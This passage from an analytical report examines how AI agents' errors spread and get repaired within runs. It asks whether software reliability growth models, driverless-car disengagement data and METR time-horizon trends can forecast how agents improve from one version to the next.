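Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread from one step to the next, but differences between runs could produce the same numbers. If agents erred on 40.4% of steps in 12% of runs of equal length, and never erred in the other runs, the combined data would show an error rate of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, even if every step were independent within a run. Real runs are not so sharply divided, but without planted errors we can't tell how much of the difference comes from errors spreading. Reasoning models resisted planted errors in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason for caution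 about the conclusion that errors spread. However, a coding agent's mistake can leave behind a damaged file, which would cause problems regardless of what the agent remembered about it.

An agent can take a correct step after a wrong one without having recovered. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct by itself. A Markov chain with only "correct step" and "wrong step" as states therefore could not distinguish a return to sensible actions from a repaired task. Rahman and colleagues count a recovery only if the agent goes on to solve the task, which happened in 30.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake.

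The recovery rate varied widely by kind of work, with agents recovering in 72% of such runs in software engineering but only 19% in computer use. Software agents were worse at noticing their mistakes, missing 76% of them in their own reasoning, but failing tests and error messages alerted them to problems, and passing tests confirmed the repairs. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less feedback for fixing them.

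If the 3.0% error rate applied independently at each step, roughly 43% of software runs, which averaged 28 steps, would contain no mistake (0.97^28). Recovering in 72% of the remaining runs would raise success to 84%. By the same calculation, 17% of terminal runs, which averaged 33 steps, would contain no mistake, and recovery would raise success to 32%. Recovery would nearly double the success rate in both cases, but it would add 41 percentage points for software runs and 15 for terminal runs.

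Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern under all four agent programs they examined, so they attribute the difference to the task and its feedback. But they did not vary the feedback while keeping the task the same, and the terminal tasks may simply have been harder to rescue. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, provides similar evidence. Most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error, but they overlooked details that no error message flagged.

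Agents do not always use feedback to correct their errors. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that sent a question meant for a colleague to the wrong person and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. They also used a language model to trace the cause of failure in 95 other failed runs, all by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs that agents saved by acting on such evidence, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

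The first fault in these runs came at a median of 18% of the way through. This doesn't show that the hazard was higher at the start, because a constant hazard also produces early first faults when most runs contain at least one. If 95% of runs had a fault, a constant hazard would put the median first fault 21% of the way through. Mittal's observation that the first error usually comes about a third of the way through a run is compatible with a constant hazard for the same reason.

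Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough to repair the failure in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The repair formula at the start of this section assumes that each error has the same chance of repair, but an agent with a bad plan may repeat the same error every time it tries.

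## How do software reliability growth models work, and how well have they predicted?

An agent that keeps following the same faulty plan needs a repair, and reliability growth models describe how repairs affect failure rates. Engineers have used these models on conventional software since the 1970s, so their predictions have a long track record.

### The test, fail, repair cycle

A failure is an event, such as a program crashing on 29 February, and a fault is the defect that causes it, such as a line of code that mishandles leap years. Testers run a program until it fails, programmers correct the fault, and testing resumes. If the corrections work, failures become rarer.

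Software does not wear out, and the National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) notes that the same inputs always produce the same result. The randomness in growth models comes from not knowing when testing will next reach an input that triggers a fault. Agents add a second source of randomness, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

The models describe two quantities. The first, μ(t), is the expected number of failures in the first t hours of testing. The second is the failure intensity λ(t), the slope of μ(t), which gives the expected number of failures per hour at that moment. In this section, t is the total testing time across all repairs, not the human time for one task. In models where failures follow a Poisson process (defined below), the chance of running for another x hours without a failure is

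R(x) = exp(−[μ(t + x) − μ(t)]).

This is the survival formula S = exp(−H) again, with expected failures in place of cumulative hazard.

### A fixed stock of faults

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first models in 1972. In their model, a program starts with an unknown number of faults, N. Each fault independently causes a failure at the same constant rate φ, and programmers remove it perfectly as soon as it does. After i − 1 repairs, N − i + 1 faults remain, so the failure rate until the next failure is

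λ_i = φ(N − i + 1).

With 100 faults and φ = 0.02 per hour, the program initially fails twice an hour. Each repair lowers the rate by 0.02, so the first repair brings it to 1.98.

The analyst estimates N and φ from the times between failures. In *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, Abdel-Ghaly (1986) explains that N has a finite estimate only if those times tend to lengthen. Otherwise the best-fitting N is infinite, which means the repairs have had no visible effect. Even a finite estimate can be unstable. In one of Abdel-Ghaly's data sets, the estimate of N was 467 after nine periods of testing, 272 after ten and 259 after 34.

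In 1979 Goel and Okumoto replaced the fixed number of faults with an expected number, a. In their model, failures follow a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, meaning that the counts in separate periods are independent but the expected rate can change over time. The failure intensity is proportional to the expected number of faults not yet found:

λ(t) = b(a − μ(t)),

where b is the detection rate for each fault. Since μ(0) = 0, the solution is

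μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) and λ(t) = ab × e^(−bt).

Pai (2002) notes in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* that these curves are mathematically equivalent to those of the Jelinski–Moranda model. The models differ in whether the initial number of faults is fixed or random.

Suppose a program has 100 expected faults and a detection rate of 0.02 per hour. After 50 hours of testing, bt = 1, and the calculation runs as follows:

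- The expected number of faults found is 100 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 63, which leaves 37.
- The failure intensity is 100 × 0.02 × e^(−1) = 0.74 per hour.
- The expected number of failures in the next hour is μ(51) − μ(50) = 0.73. This is slightly below 0.74 because repairs continue during the hour.
- The chance of a failure-free hour is therefore e^(−0.73) = 48%.

If the model is right, another 50 hours of testing would find only 23 more faults, and raising the chance of a failure-free hour to 99% would take about 264 hours of testing in total.

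### Faults that never run out

In the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number of failures can never exceed a. The logarithmic model that Musa and Okumoto published in 1984 has no such limit. Each expected failure lowers the intensity by the same percentage, instead of the same amount:

λ = λ₀ × e^(−θμ),

where λ₀ is the initial intensity and θ sets how much each repair helps. Solving for μ gives

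μ(t) = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ₀θt) and λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt).

Early repairs therefore help much more than later ones. In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, Wood (1996) acknowledges that no program contains infinitely many faults, but argues that the number may be infinite in practice because programmers rewrite the code before they have found every fault.

The power-law model also has no upper limit. In 1964 Duane noticed that cumulative failures of hardware systems roughly followed a power of time:

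μ(t) = c × t^γ and λ(t) = cγ × t^(γ−1).

Reliability improves if γ is below 1, stays constant if γ equals 1 and worsens if γ is above 1. Crow, whose work appeared in reports of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), added the assumption that failures follow a Poisson process. Engineers call the result the Crow–AMSAA model. One drawback is that the model's failure intensity is infinite at the start of testing when γ is below 1.

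The power law's intensity has the same formula as the Weibull hazard, and Abdel-Ghaly warns that several authors have confused the two. The Weibull hazard describes the time to one failure, while the power law describes repeated failures of a system that engineers keep repairing. An agent could have a rising hazard within each task and still fail less often with every new version.

The table compares the three models for a program with 63 expected failures in its first 50 hours. The Goel–Okumoto column continues the example above. The Musa–Okumoto curve also starts at two failures per hour, and the power law has γ = 0.6.

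| | Goel–Okumoto | Musa–Okumoto | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures by 25 hours | 39 | 38 | 42 |
| Expected failures by 50 hours | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Failures per hour at 50 hours | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Expected failures by 250 hours | 99 | 151 | 166 |
| Failures per hour at 250 hours | 0.013 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a failure-free next hour at 250 hours | 99% | 77% | 67% |

A tester with 50 hours of data would struggle to choose between the models, because their expected failure counts at 25 hours differ by at most four, and a count of that size typically varies by about six by chance. But at 250 hours, the power law predicts about thirty times as many failures per hour as the Goel–Okumoto model. The formulas for agents' success curves have the same problem at 99% reliability.

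In all three models, failures are most frequent at the start of testing. S-shaped models allow for failures being found slowly at first, for example because testers are still learning how the program works. One version has μ(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)). With a = 100 and b = 0.02, it gives only 26 expected failures by 50 hours, when the failure intensity peaks.

### Unequal faults and failed repairs

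Jelinski and Moranda's model gives every fault the same failure rate. In 1981 Littlewood proposed a model in which each fault has its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution. Faults with high rates tend to cause failures early, so programmers remove them first and the remaining faults have lower rates on average. This is the same frailty effect described earlier, but with faults instead of tasks.

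Suppose the program again starts with 100 faults and about two failures per hour, but ten of the faults each cause 0.1 failures per hour and the other ninety each cause 0.011. After 50 hours, about 52 faults should remain, compared with 37 if all faults were equal. The failure intensity is nevertheless lower, at 0.58 per hour compared with 0.74, because nearly all the frequent faults have been fixed. By 250 hours, the intensity is more than four times what equal faults would give, because the remaining faults take longer to find. A model that assumes equal faults can therefore be too optimistic late in testing, and the number of remaining faults does not by itself determine how often the program will fail.

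Repairs can also fail. A variant in Tian (2023, *Software Reliability and Safety*) sets the failure rate after i − 1 attempted repairs at φ(N − p(i − 1)), where p is the chance that a repair works. If p is 0.9 in the earlier example, the rate after 63 attempted repairs is 0.87 per hour instead of 0.74. The variant allows for repairs that do nothing, but not for repairs that make the program worse.

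Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model allows for repairs that make a program less reliable. After each repair, the program gets a new failure rate, drawn at random from a gamma distribution with shape α and mean α/ψ(i). If ψ(i) rises with the number of repairs, for example as ψ₀ + ψ₁i, failure rates fall on average, but any single draw can be higher than the last. With α = 2 and a ψ that rises by 5% at each repair, the new rate is higher than the old one 48% of the time, so the improvement shows only over many repairs.

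Averaging over the possible rates gives the chance of surviving x hours after the latest repair:

R(x) = (ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + x))^α.

The hazard is α/(ψ(i) + x), so it falls as the program runs without failing, even though nobody has changed the program. It falls because a long run without failure is evidence that the last repair was good.

### Assumptions to test on agents

Four of these models' assumptions matter most for forecasting how agents behave. Wood compared these assumptions with actual practice at Tandem Computers, which sold systems to businesses that needed continuous service.

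| Assumption | What Wood found at Tandem |
|---|---|
| The operational profile is stable, and tests match it | Customers used so many configurations and applications that it was hard to define a profile. Tests concentrated on basic functions, error recovery and areas with past problems. |
| Failures are independent | This was reasonable, except that poorly tested sections of code produced a disproportionate share of faults. |
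| Repairs remove faults and add none | Repairs introduced new faults. Retesting was usually less thorough than the original testing, so it was less likely to find them. |
| Exposure has a consistent measure | Only the computer's running time gave credible results. The number of tests did not, since some suites ran 100 tests in an hour while some single tests took 24 hours. |

A new version of an agent can break several of these assumptions at once, because retraining may change its behaviour on every task and users may give it different work. Different violations can push a forecast in different directions. Wood notes that adding new features during testing makes the curve of cumulative faults flatten more slowly, while repeating old tests can make it flatten faster.

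The models also require evidence that reliability is improving. In *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022) recommend a statistical test for a falling failure rate before fitting any model. *Predicting Field Defects Based on Software Test Results* (2006) proposes a different method for products that reach release without such a trend, since standard growth models do not apply to them, and tries it on the OpenBSD operating system and a telecommunications system.

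### How researchers score the forecasts

By the 1980s there were many models and little agreement on which to trust. Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) observed in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* that different models could give very different predictions of future reliability. They developed ways for users to choose a model for their own application, instead of looking for the best model overall.

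Abdel-Ghaly's thesis from the same year sets out the methods in detail. A forecast needs a model, a way to estimate its parameters and a way to turn those estimates into predictions, and it can go wrong at any of these stages. Abdel-Ghaly therefore scored the predictions themselves. After each failure, the analyst fits the model to the earlier failures, predicts when the next one will happen and compares the prediction with the actual time. Three measures summarise the results:

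- The u-plot checks for bias. For each failure, u is the probability the model gave to a failure by the time it actually happened. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many small values mean that failures came sooner than predicted, so the model was too optimistic.
- The y-plot checks whether the errors change over time. In one data set, every model's u values were too small in the first half and too large in the second. The errors cancelled out, so most of the models looked unbiased overall.
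- The prequential likelihood multiplies together the probability densities that the model assigned to the observed times. The ratio between two models' scores shows which predicted better, but not whether either was accurate enough to use.

Abdel-Ghaly applied these methods to 18 records of times between failures and 11 records of failure counts. No model was consistently best, and for one record none was good enough to recommend. The Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models tended to be too optimistic, while the Littlewood–Verrall and power-law models tended to be too pessimistic. The Jelinski–Moranda family, which includes the Goel–Okumoto model, did worse than other models on most records. Abdel-Ghaly attributed this to the assumption that all faults have the same rate.

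Tian suggests reporting a range from an optimistic and a pessimistic model instead of a single estimate. At 250 hours in the example above, the chance of a failure-free hour would be between 67% and 99%. This range shows the uncertainty more fairly than any one model, but it is too wide for many decisions.

### Where the models predicted well

Wood's results at Tandem are among the most encouraging. Wood used data from system tests to predict how many faults remained, then compared the predictions with the number found in the first year after release. The predictions were 33, 33 and 10, and the actual numbers were 34, 28 and 9. The second number in each list covers two releases combined. The simple Goel–Okumoto model gave more stable and more accurate predictions than the eight others Wood tried.

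However, Wood had to change the data or the method for each release, so the three successes do not show how accurate the next forecast would be. For the combined releases, for example, Wood adjusted the failure times to estimate when the faults would have appeared if code added during testing had been there from the start. The estimates were also unstable early in testing. For one release, the correct total was about 100 faults, but in the seventh week the model predicted 400 when Wood measured testing as a percentage of planned hours and 5,000 when Wood used the hours themselves.

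Wood predicted the number of remaining faults because test hours were difficult to convert into equivalent customer use. The accurate predictions therefore concern how many different problems customers would find, not how often their systems would fail.

Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013) ran a broader test in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models using defects data*. They fitted eight models to the first two thirds of each of 50 failure records and used them to predict the rest. The table shows how often five of the models both fitted the early data well and predicted the final number of failures to within 10%.

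| Model | System tests (22 records) | Use after release (10 records) | Open-source projects (18 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The Musa–Okumoto model did best on system tests, but on the open-source records it succeeded only once and tended to predict too many failures. The S-shaped Gompertz model did best on the open-source records. Ullah and colleagues suggest that users and reviewers of open-source software may be slow to react to a new release, which would produce an S-shaped curve. But the open-source records did not separate failures during testing from failures in use, so the comparison with industrial software is uncertain.

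The 10% threshold is also more lenient than it sounds, because the final number includes failures already in the model's data. If 80 of 100 failures have happened, a forecast of 90 in total is within about 10%, but it misses half of the 20 still to come. Even so, no model met the threshold on more than 55% of the records in any group.

### Good fits and poor forecasts

A close fit to past failures is weak evidence that a model will predict future ones. The Musa–Okumoto model fitted all 18 of the open-source records, but its prediction came within 10% of the final number for only one of them.

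The largest of these studies measured only fit. Mičko and colleagues fitted nine models to 383,788 fault reports from 88 open-source projects. On average, the models explained between 90% and 98% of the variation in the cumulative number of reports. A log-logistic growth curve ranked first for fit, but the models' scores on the Akaike information criterion did not differ significantly. These high percentages are unsurprising because a cumulative count can only rise, and most smooth rising curves will follow it fairly closely.

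The rankings also varied by type of project. The log-logistic curve explained over 99% of the variation for system tools but 87% for database and data-analysis projects, where a variant of the Goel–Okumoto model explained 99%. Mičko and colleagues acknowledge that a model that fits well can predict poorly. They cite an earlier study of five open-source projects in which the Weibull growth model fitted well but made the worst predictions.

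Fault reports from open-source projects are also a poor measure of reliability because they rarely show how much people used the software. If the number of users doubles, reports may increase even if each user sees fewer failures.

### Why no one model wins everywhere

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, assessed these models for defence systems in 2015 and judged them to have "at best, limited use" for predicting future reliability. Its main reason was that repairs often introduce new faults, so reliability does not improve steadily. The same software can also have different failure rates in different uses, so a curve based only on testing time leaves out part of what determines reliability. And if a program passes all its tests, there are no failures to fit many of the models to. The council preferred predictions based on measurements of the code, such as its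 complexity and how much of it has recently changed.

A harsher review, *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, found no model good enough to estimate the chance of a failure in an hour of operation. Much of the data comes from testing, where managers probably care more about finding many faults cheaply than about imitating how customers use the software. A model might therefore correctly predict the next fault in testing but give little information about what customers will experience.

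These criticisms are consistent with the mixed record. Whether failures follow a Goel–Okumoto curve, a power law or an S-shape depends on how much the faults differ, how good the repairs are and how testers choose their tests. These conditions vary between projects, and analysts cannot read them directly from a list of failure times. Tandem was a single company that measured running time and adjusted its method for each release, so its better forecasts do not contradict the poorer results elsewhere.

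Abdel-Ghaly tested how well models predict the near future and cautioned that a model that makes accurate short-term predictions may not accurately predict how much more testing a program needs to reach a target reliability.

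## Can growth models predict how agents improve from one version to the next?

No published study appears to have fitted a reliability growth model to the failures of successive versions of an AI agent. Pan and colleagues list growth models that account for the AI model's version as a direction for future research. Forecasters instead extrapolate METR's trend in T50. This method doesn't use faults or repairs, which growth models need and which are hard to define for agents.

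### Faults, repairs and versions

Pan and colleagues suggest treating retraining, policy revisions and tighter permissions as repairs. The table extends their mapping and lists where each match fails.

| Term | Conventional software | AI agent | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Hours of testing | Task-hours, tool calls or training compute | The work that improves an agent is separate from the runs that measure it |
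| Fault | A defect in the code | A missing skill or a bad habit | Nobody can list or count them |
| Repair | An edit to the faulty code | Retraining, new instructions, different tools or tighter permissions | One change can affect every task |
| Version | The program after a repair | A model together with its software and tools | Each part can change separately |

In conventional testing, testers find faults and measure how often the program fails during the same hours of running time. Developers improve agents mainly through training, and METR's runs only measure how often the resulting agents fail. A growth model for agents would therefore need one measure of exposure for the work that improves agents and another for the runs used to count failures.

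Counting faults is even harder, because retraining adjusts a whole model at once, whereas a programmer can correct the line that mishandles leap years and leave the rest of the program alone. If each unsolved benchmark task counted as a fault, an agent that solved all 228 of METR's tasks would have no faults left, even if it still failed most month-long projects. A Goel–Okumoto model fitted to the number of solved tasks would mainly estimate the size of the benchmark.

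Changes to an agent can also make it worse at some tasks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical systems. Each model made five attempts at each task, first by answering in a single pass and then with each of two agent programs, which let it run and revise its code. With one program, SimpleAgent, 41 of the 102 combinations of model and task improved and 12 got worse. With the other, OpenHands, 31 improved and 18 got worse, including five in which the model no longer succeeded at all.

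Some of these losses are probably due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 60% in both settings has a 37% chance of fewer successes in the second set of five attempts than in the first. Real losses are also plausible. The Littlewood–Verrall model could allow for them because it lets a repair raise the failure rate, but the Goel–Okumoto model could not.

Upgrading the model inside an agent carries a similar risk. *AgentSPEX* (2026), which introduces a language for specifying agents, warns that when an agent's code mixes instructions with control logic, a small change in the model's behaviour may require changes to both.

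An agent's success rate can rise without any change to the agent. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) tested two models on old and new releases of six applications. The success rate was higher on the newest release than on the oldest in all 12 pairings of model and application. In QGIS, a mapping program, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 41% to 69%, which corresponds to a 58% drop in cumulative hazard. QGIS's developers had improved the program for human users, but a growth model fitted only to the agent's failures would show the gain as an improvement in the agent.

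Researchers have used growth models on simpler AI systems. Pan and colleagues describe a growth model for an image classifier that its developers retrained while attacking it with distorted images. The classifier's accuracy sometimes fell before it recovered. Each of its failures was one misclassified image, whereas an agent's failure can result from hundreds of actions.

### A growth curve without repairs

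*Measuring the Unmeasurable* claims a direct link between agents and the Goel–Okumoto model. It starts from the one-state chain described earlier, in which an agent succeeds with probability μ and fails with probability ε at each step. If both probabilities are small and ε is far smaller than μ, the chance of success within d steps approaches

R(d) = 1 − e^(−μd).

This matches the Goel–Okumoto formula a(1 − e^(−bt)) with a = 1 and b = μ. The paper concludes that the limit explains when growth-model estimates are meaningful for records of agents' runs.

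The formulas match, but they describe different events. The Goel–Okumoto curve counts the faults that testers find as they repeatedly run and repair a program. R(d) is the chance that an unchanged agent has finished a single task. With μ = 5%, the agent finishes within 20 steps 63% of the time and within 40 steps 86% of the time, with no repairs in between. The same formula applies to any single event with a constant rate, such as the decay of a radioactive atom.

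The limit also removes failure from the model, because every run eventually succeeds when ε is negligible compared with μ. The curve then describes only how long success takes. It could help someone choose a step limit for an agent, but it can't predict the next version's failure rate.

### Driverless cars as a precedent

The closest precedent comes from driverless cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report disengagements, which occur when the car or its safety driver ends automatic driving. The companies also report mileage, so analysts can calculate disengagements per mile.

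Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied reports from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled the disengagement rate of car i on day t as

λ_i(t) = λ₀(t) × x_i(t),

where x_i(t) is the distance the car drove that day and λ₀(t) is a rate per mile shared by the company's whole fleet. They tried three growth formulas for λ₀ and a flexible curve.

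Of the three formulas, a Gompertz curve fit the Waymo and Cruise data best, a Weibull growth curve fit Pony AI best, and the Musa–Okumoto model fit Zoox best, where it reduced to a constant rate. A more flexible curve described the Waymo and Pony AI data much better than any of the three, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability had improved overall, but Pony AI's steep early improvement was based on very little driving. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day.

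Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same reports by month, assuming that each company's rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month. In a Poisson process the variance equals the mean, so a monthly count averaging about nine disengagements would typically vary by three either way. If disengagements cluster, for example because of a difficult new route, the counts vary more and any trend is less certain. To allow for this overdispersion, Pan and colleagues estimated the ratio of actual to expected variance, φ, and multiplied the standard errors by √φ.

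| Company | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% (−20.4% to −6.2%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |

The correction moved Waymo's estimated trend from 1.9 standard errors below zero to 1.3 below. The corrected interval for the change in its disengagement rate over 24 months runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor Waymo instead of reporting progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained significant.

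Overdispersion would be a bigger problem for agents because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Near GPT-5's T50, the correlation between runs was roughly 0.7. With six runs per task, the variance of the failure count would be 4.5 times (1 + 5 × 0.7) what it would be if the runs were independent. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the standard errors by a factor of about two.

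The vehicle results are hard to interpret even with good mileage data. A company can lower its disengagement rate by choosing easier roads, and safety drivers may intervene too early or miss a hazard. The reports also give dates instead of software versions, so neither analysis can show which update caused an improvement.

### How fast METR's horizons have grown

METR does record which model produced each result. Kwa and colleagues, who reported the seven-month doubling time, noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites *The Information* for a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update. The table also includes the 129-day estimate mentioned earlier.

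| Data | Doubling time | Growth in T50 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Models since 2023 | 129 days | 7.1 times |
| METR's enlarged suite, up to GPT-5.2 (Moss's estimate) | 4.3 months (3.7–5.1) | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

These estimates come from more than one set of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because some older models were no longer available. The November update also added new tasks.

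Within a given set of tasks, the doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, treating human times as uncertain instead of exact. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope.

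An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, which would understate the horizons of recent agents and make progress look slower than it was.

### From a longer horizon to a lower failure rate

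If the hazard λ is constant, it equals ln 2/T50, so doubling T50 halves it. Failures per human hour would fall by 70% in a year if T50 doubled every seven months, and by 90% if it doubled every 3.6 months.

If success follows a Weibull curve, doubling the horizon at every success rate divides the cumulative hazard at a fixed task length by 2^κ. With κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by 34%, compared with 50% under a constant hazard rate (κ = 1). For a task that an agent completes half the time today, the table shows the success rate of an agent released a year later if the trend continues.

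| Doubling time | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 81% | 71% | 72% |
| 129 days | 91% | 81% | 83% |
| 3.6 months | 93% | 84% | 86% |

For example, T50 grows tenfold under the 3.6-month trend, and the Weibull success rate is exp(−0.693 × 10^(−0.6)) = 84%. That is a 16% failure rate, more than double the 7% forecast under a constant hazard. A forecaster who knew the trend in T50 exactly would still need the shape of the success curve to predict the failure rate on a particular task.

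### Why the hazard might fall exponentially

A steady doubling time would follow if the hazard were a power of some input that grows exponentially. Let C be training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and suppose that

λ = A × C^(−α),

where A and α are constants. If C doubles every D months, then C = C₀ × 2^(t/D), where t is now calendar time in months. Substituting gives

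λ = λ₀ × 2^(−αt/D).

The hazard therefore halves, and T50 doubles, every D/α months. If compute quadruples each year, D is six months, so T50 doubles every seven months if α = 0.86 and every 3.6 months if α = 1.67. If the input instead grows tenfold a year, T50 doubles every 3.6 months with an α of about 1. The same derivation works for training data or research effort, so we can't tell from the trend alone which input matters.

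We can't tell from METR's trend which growth model is right, either. In the Goel–Okumoto model, failure intensity falls exponentially with testing time, so a constant amount of testing each month would produce a steady doubling time. Halving the intensity requires doubling the total exposure in the later stages of the Musa–Okumoto model, and multiplying it by 5.7 in the power-law model with γ = 0.6. All three models could reproduce the trend if exposure grew at a different rate in each, but their predictions would differ if developers stopped increasing their effort.

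A theory posted on the forum LessWrong would explain the power law. It treats the time a human takes on a task as a rough measure of how many subtasks the task has. Each agent cannot do some fraction h of all possible subtasks, so it completes a task of n subtasks with probability (1 − h)^n, and its T50 is about 0.69/h subtasks. Training on more relevant examples reduces h. If h falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, and the data grow exponentially, T50 grows exponentially too.

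The theory explains why an agent might fail the same task every time, since the task may contain a subtask the agent can't do. It does not explain GPT-5's mixed results on about a third of the tasks near its T50, unless GPT-5 completes some subtasks only part of the time. It also implies a constant hazard across tasks, but the fitted curves are flatter than a constant hazard would produce.

The theory's main weakness is that it assumes the power law and never measures the amount of relevant data, so it can't predict α. Its author acknowledges not knowing why h should shrink this way. The theory does make the testable prediction that horizons will grow more slowly once developers can no longer increase training data and compute so quickly. The November 2026 update found no slowdown, but that counts against the theory only if the growth of those inputs had already slowed.

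### Whether all horizons grow together

A forecast at high reliability also assumes that the success curve keeps its shape as it stretches toward longer tasks. For a Weibull curve, κ stays fixed while the scale s grows, so T50, T80 and T99 grow by the same factor. If κ instead rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while T50 stays the same, T80 rises by 31% and T99 becomes 2.7 times as long. With κ fixed and a 3.6-month doubling time, T99 would take five months to grow that much. A change in κ too small for METR to detect could therefore affect T99 more than several months of progress in T50.

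The available trends are consistent with a fixed κ. In METR's original data, T50 and T80 doubled at almost the same rate. On the enlarged suite, T50 grew by a factor of 2.9 and T80 by a factor of 2.8 between GPT-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview. However, Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the T50 of GPT-5.2 but almost the same T80, so similar growth in T50 and T80 between two particular models may be luck.

METR also warns that T50 and T80 are not fully independent estimates, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. If an agent improves on tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve can flatten and T80 can fall, even if the agent does no worse on easier tasks. The comparisons by Barry and by Nguyen and Fithian provide better evidence for a fixed κ. In them, curves with a shared slope predicted unseen tasks better than curves with separate slopes, though the comparisons did not extend to 99%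 reliability.

### A backtest on 2026 releases

The table tests the trends by predicting the T50 of models released in 2026 from two 2025 models, GPT-5 (August, about 3.5 hours) and GPT-5.2 (December, 5.9 hours). It uses METR's enlarged suite throughout and rounds the time between releases to whole months. Each prediction multiplies the starting T50 by 2 raised to the number of doublings in the interval.

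| Starting model | Predicted model | 7-month doubling | 129-day doubling | 3.6-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6, 6 months later | 6.3 h | 9.3 h | 11.1 h | 12.0 h |
| GPT-5 | Claude Mythos Preview, 8 months later | 7.7 h | 13.0 h | 16.3 h | 17.4 h |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 2 months later | 7.2 h | 8.2 h | 8.7 h | 12.0 h |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview, 4 months later | 8.8 h | 11.3 h | 12.7 h | 17.4 h |

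Every prediction is too low. The seven-month trend predicts roughly half the measured value, and the 3.6-month trend comes closest. Forecasters could have used a rate close to the 129-day trend before either model came out, because METR's January 2026 update put the recent doubling time at about four months. The 3.6-month estimate uses later data, so its better results partly reflect hindsight.

The measurements are also uncertain. The estimate for GPT-5 predates METR's March 2026 correction, which could lower the first two rows of predictions by up to 20%. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains all the predictions for that model. The estimate for Mythos Preview exceeds 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its suite unreliable.

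Both models whose T50 was predicted set records, and choosing record-setters favours fast trends. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, had a T50 of 6.4 hours, and GPT-5.4, from March, had one of 5.7 hours. Even the seven-month trend, starting from GPT-5.2, predicts more for each, at 7.2 and 7.9 hours. OpenAI's models had no measured growth from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. METR's trend describes how the best available agent improves over time, not how much a developer's next version will improve.

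Comparing two releases that came out close together can be misleading. In *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov used METR's figures from before the March correction, which were 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 870 for Opus 4.6. The models came out 56 days apart, which gives a doubling time of 49 days. But akimakimov also calculated that 870 minutes was 1.95 times the long-run trend, or 1.43 standard deviations above it. If those deviations are on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.6, so new models would often land 60% above or 40% below the trend even if it were perfectly steady.

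The November update is a rougher test, using a different set of tasks. According to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. For eleven months after GPT-5.2, the seven-month trend predicts 18 hours, the 129-day trend 36 hours and the 3.6-month trend 49 hours. The two faster trends are again closer, although the human times for many of the longest tasks are only estimates. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

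### Four futures from the same data

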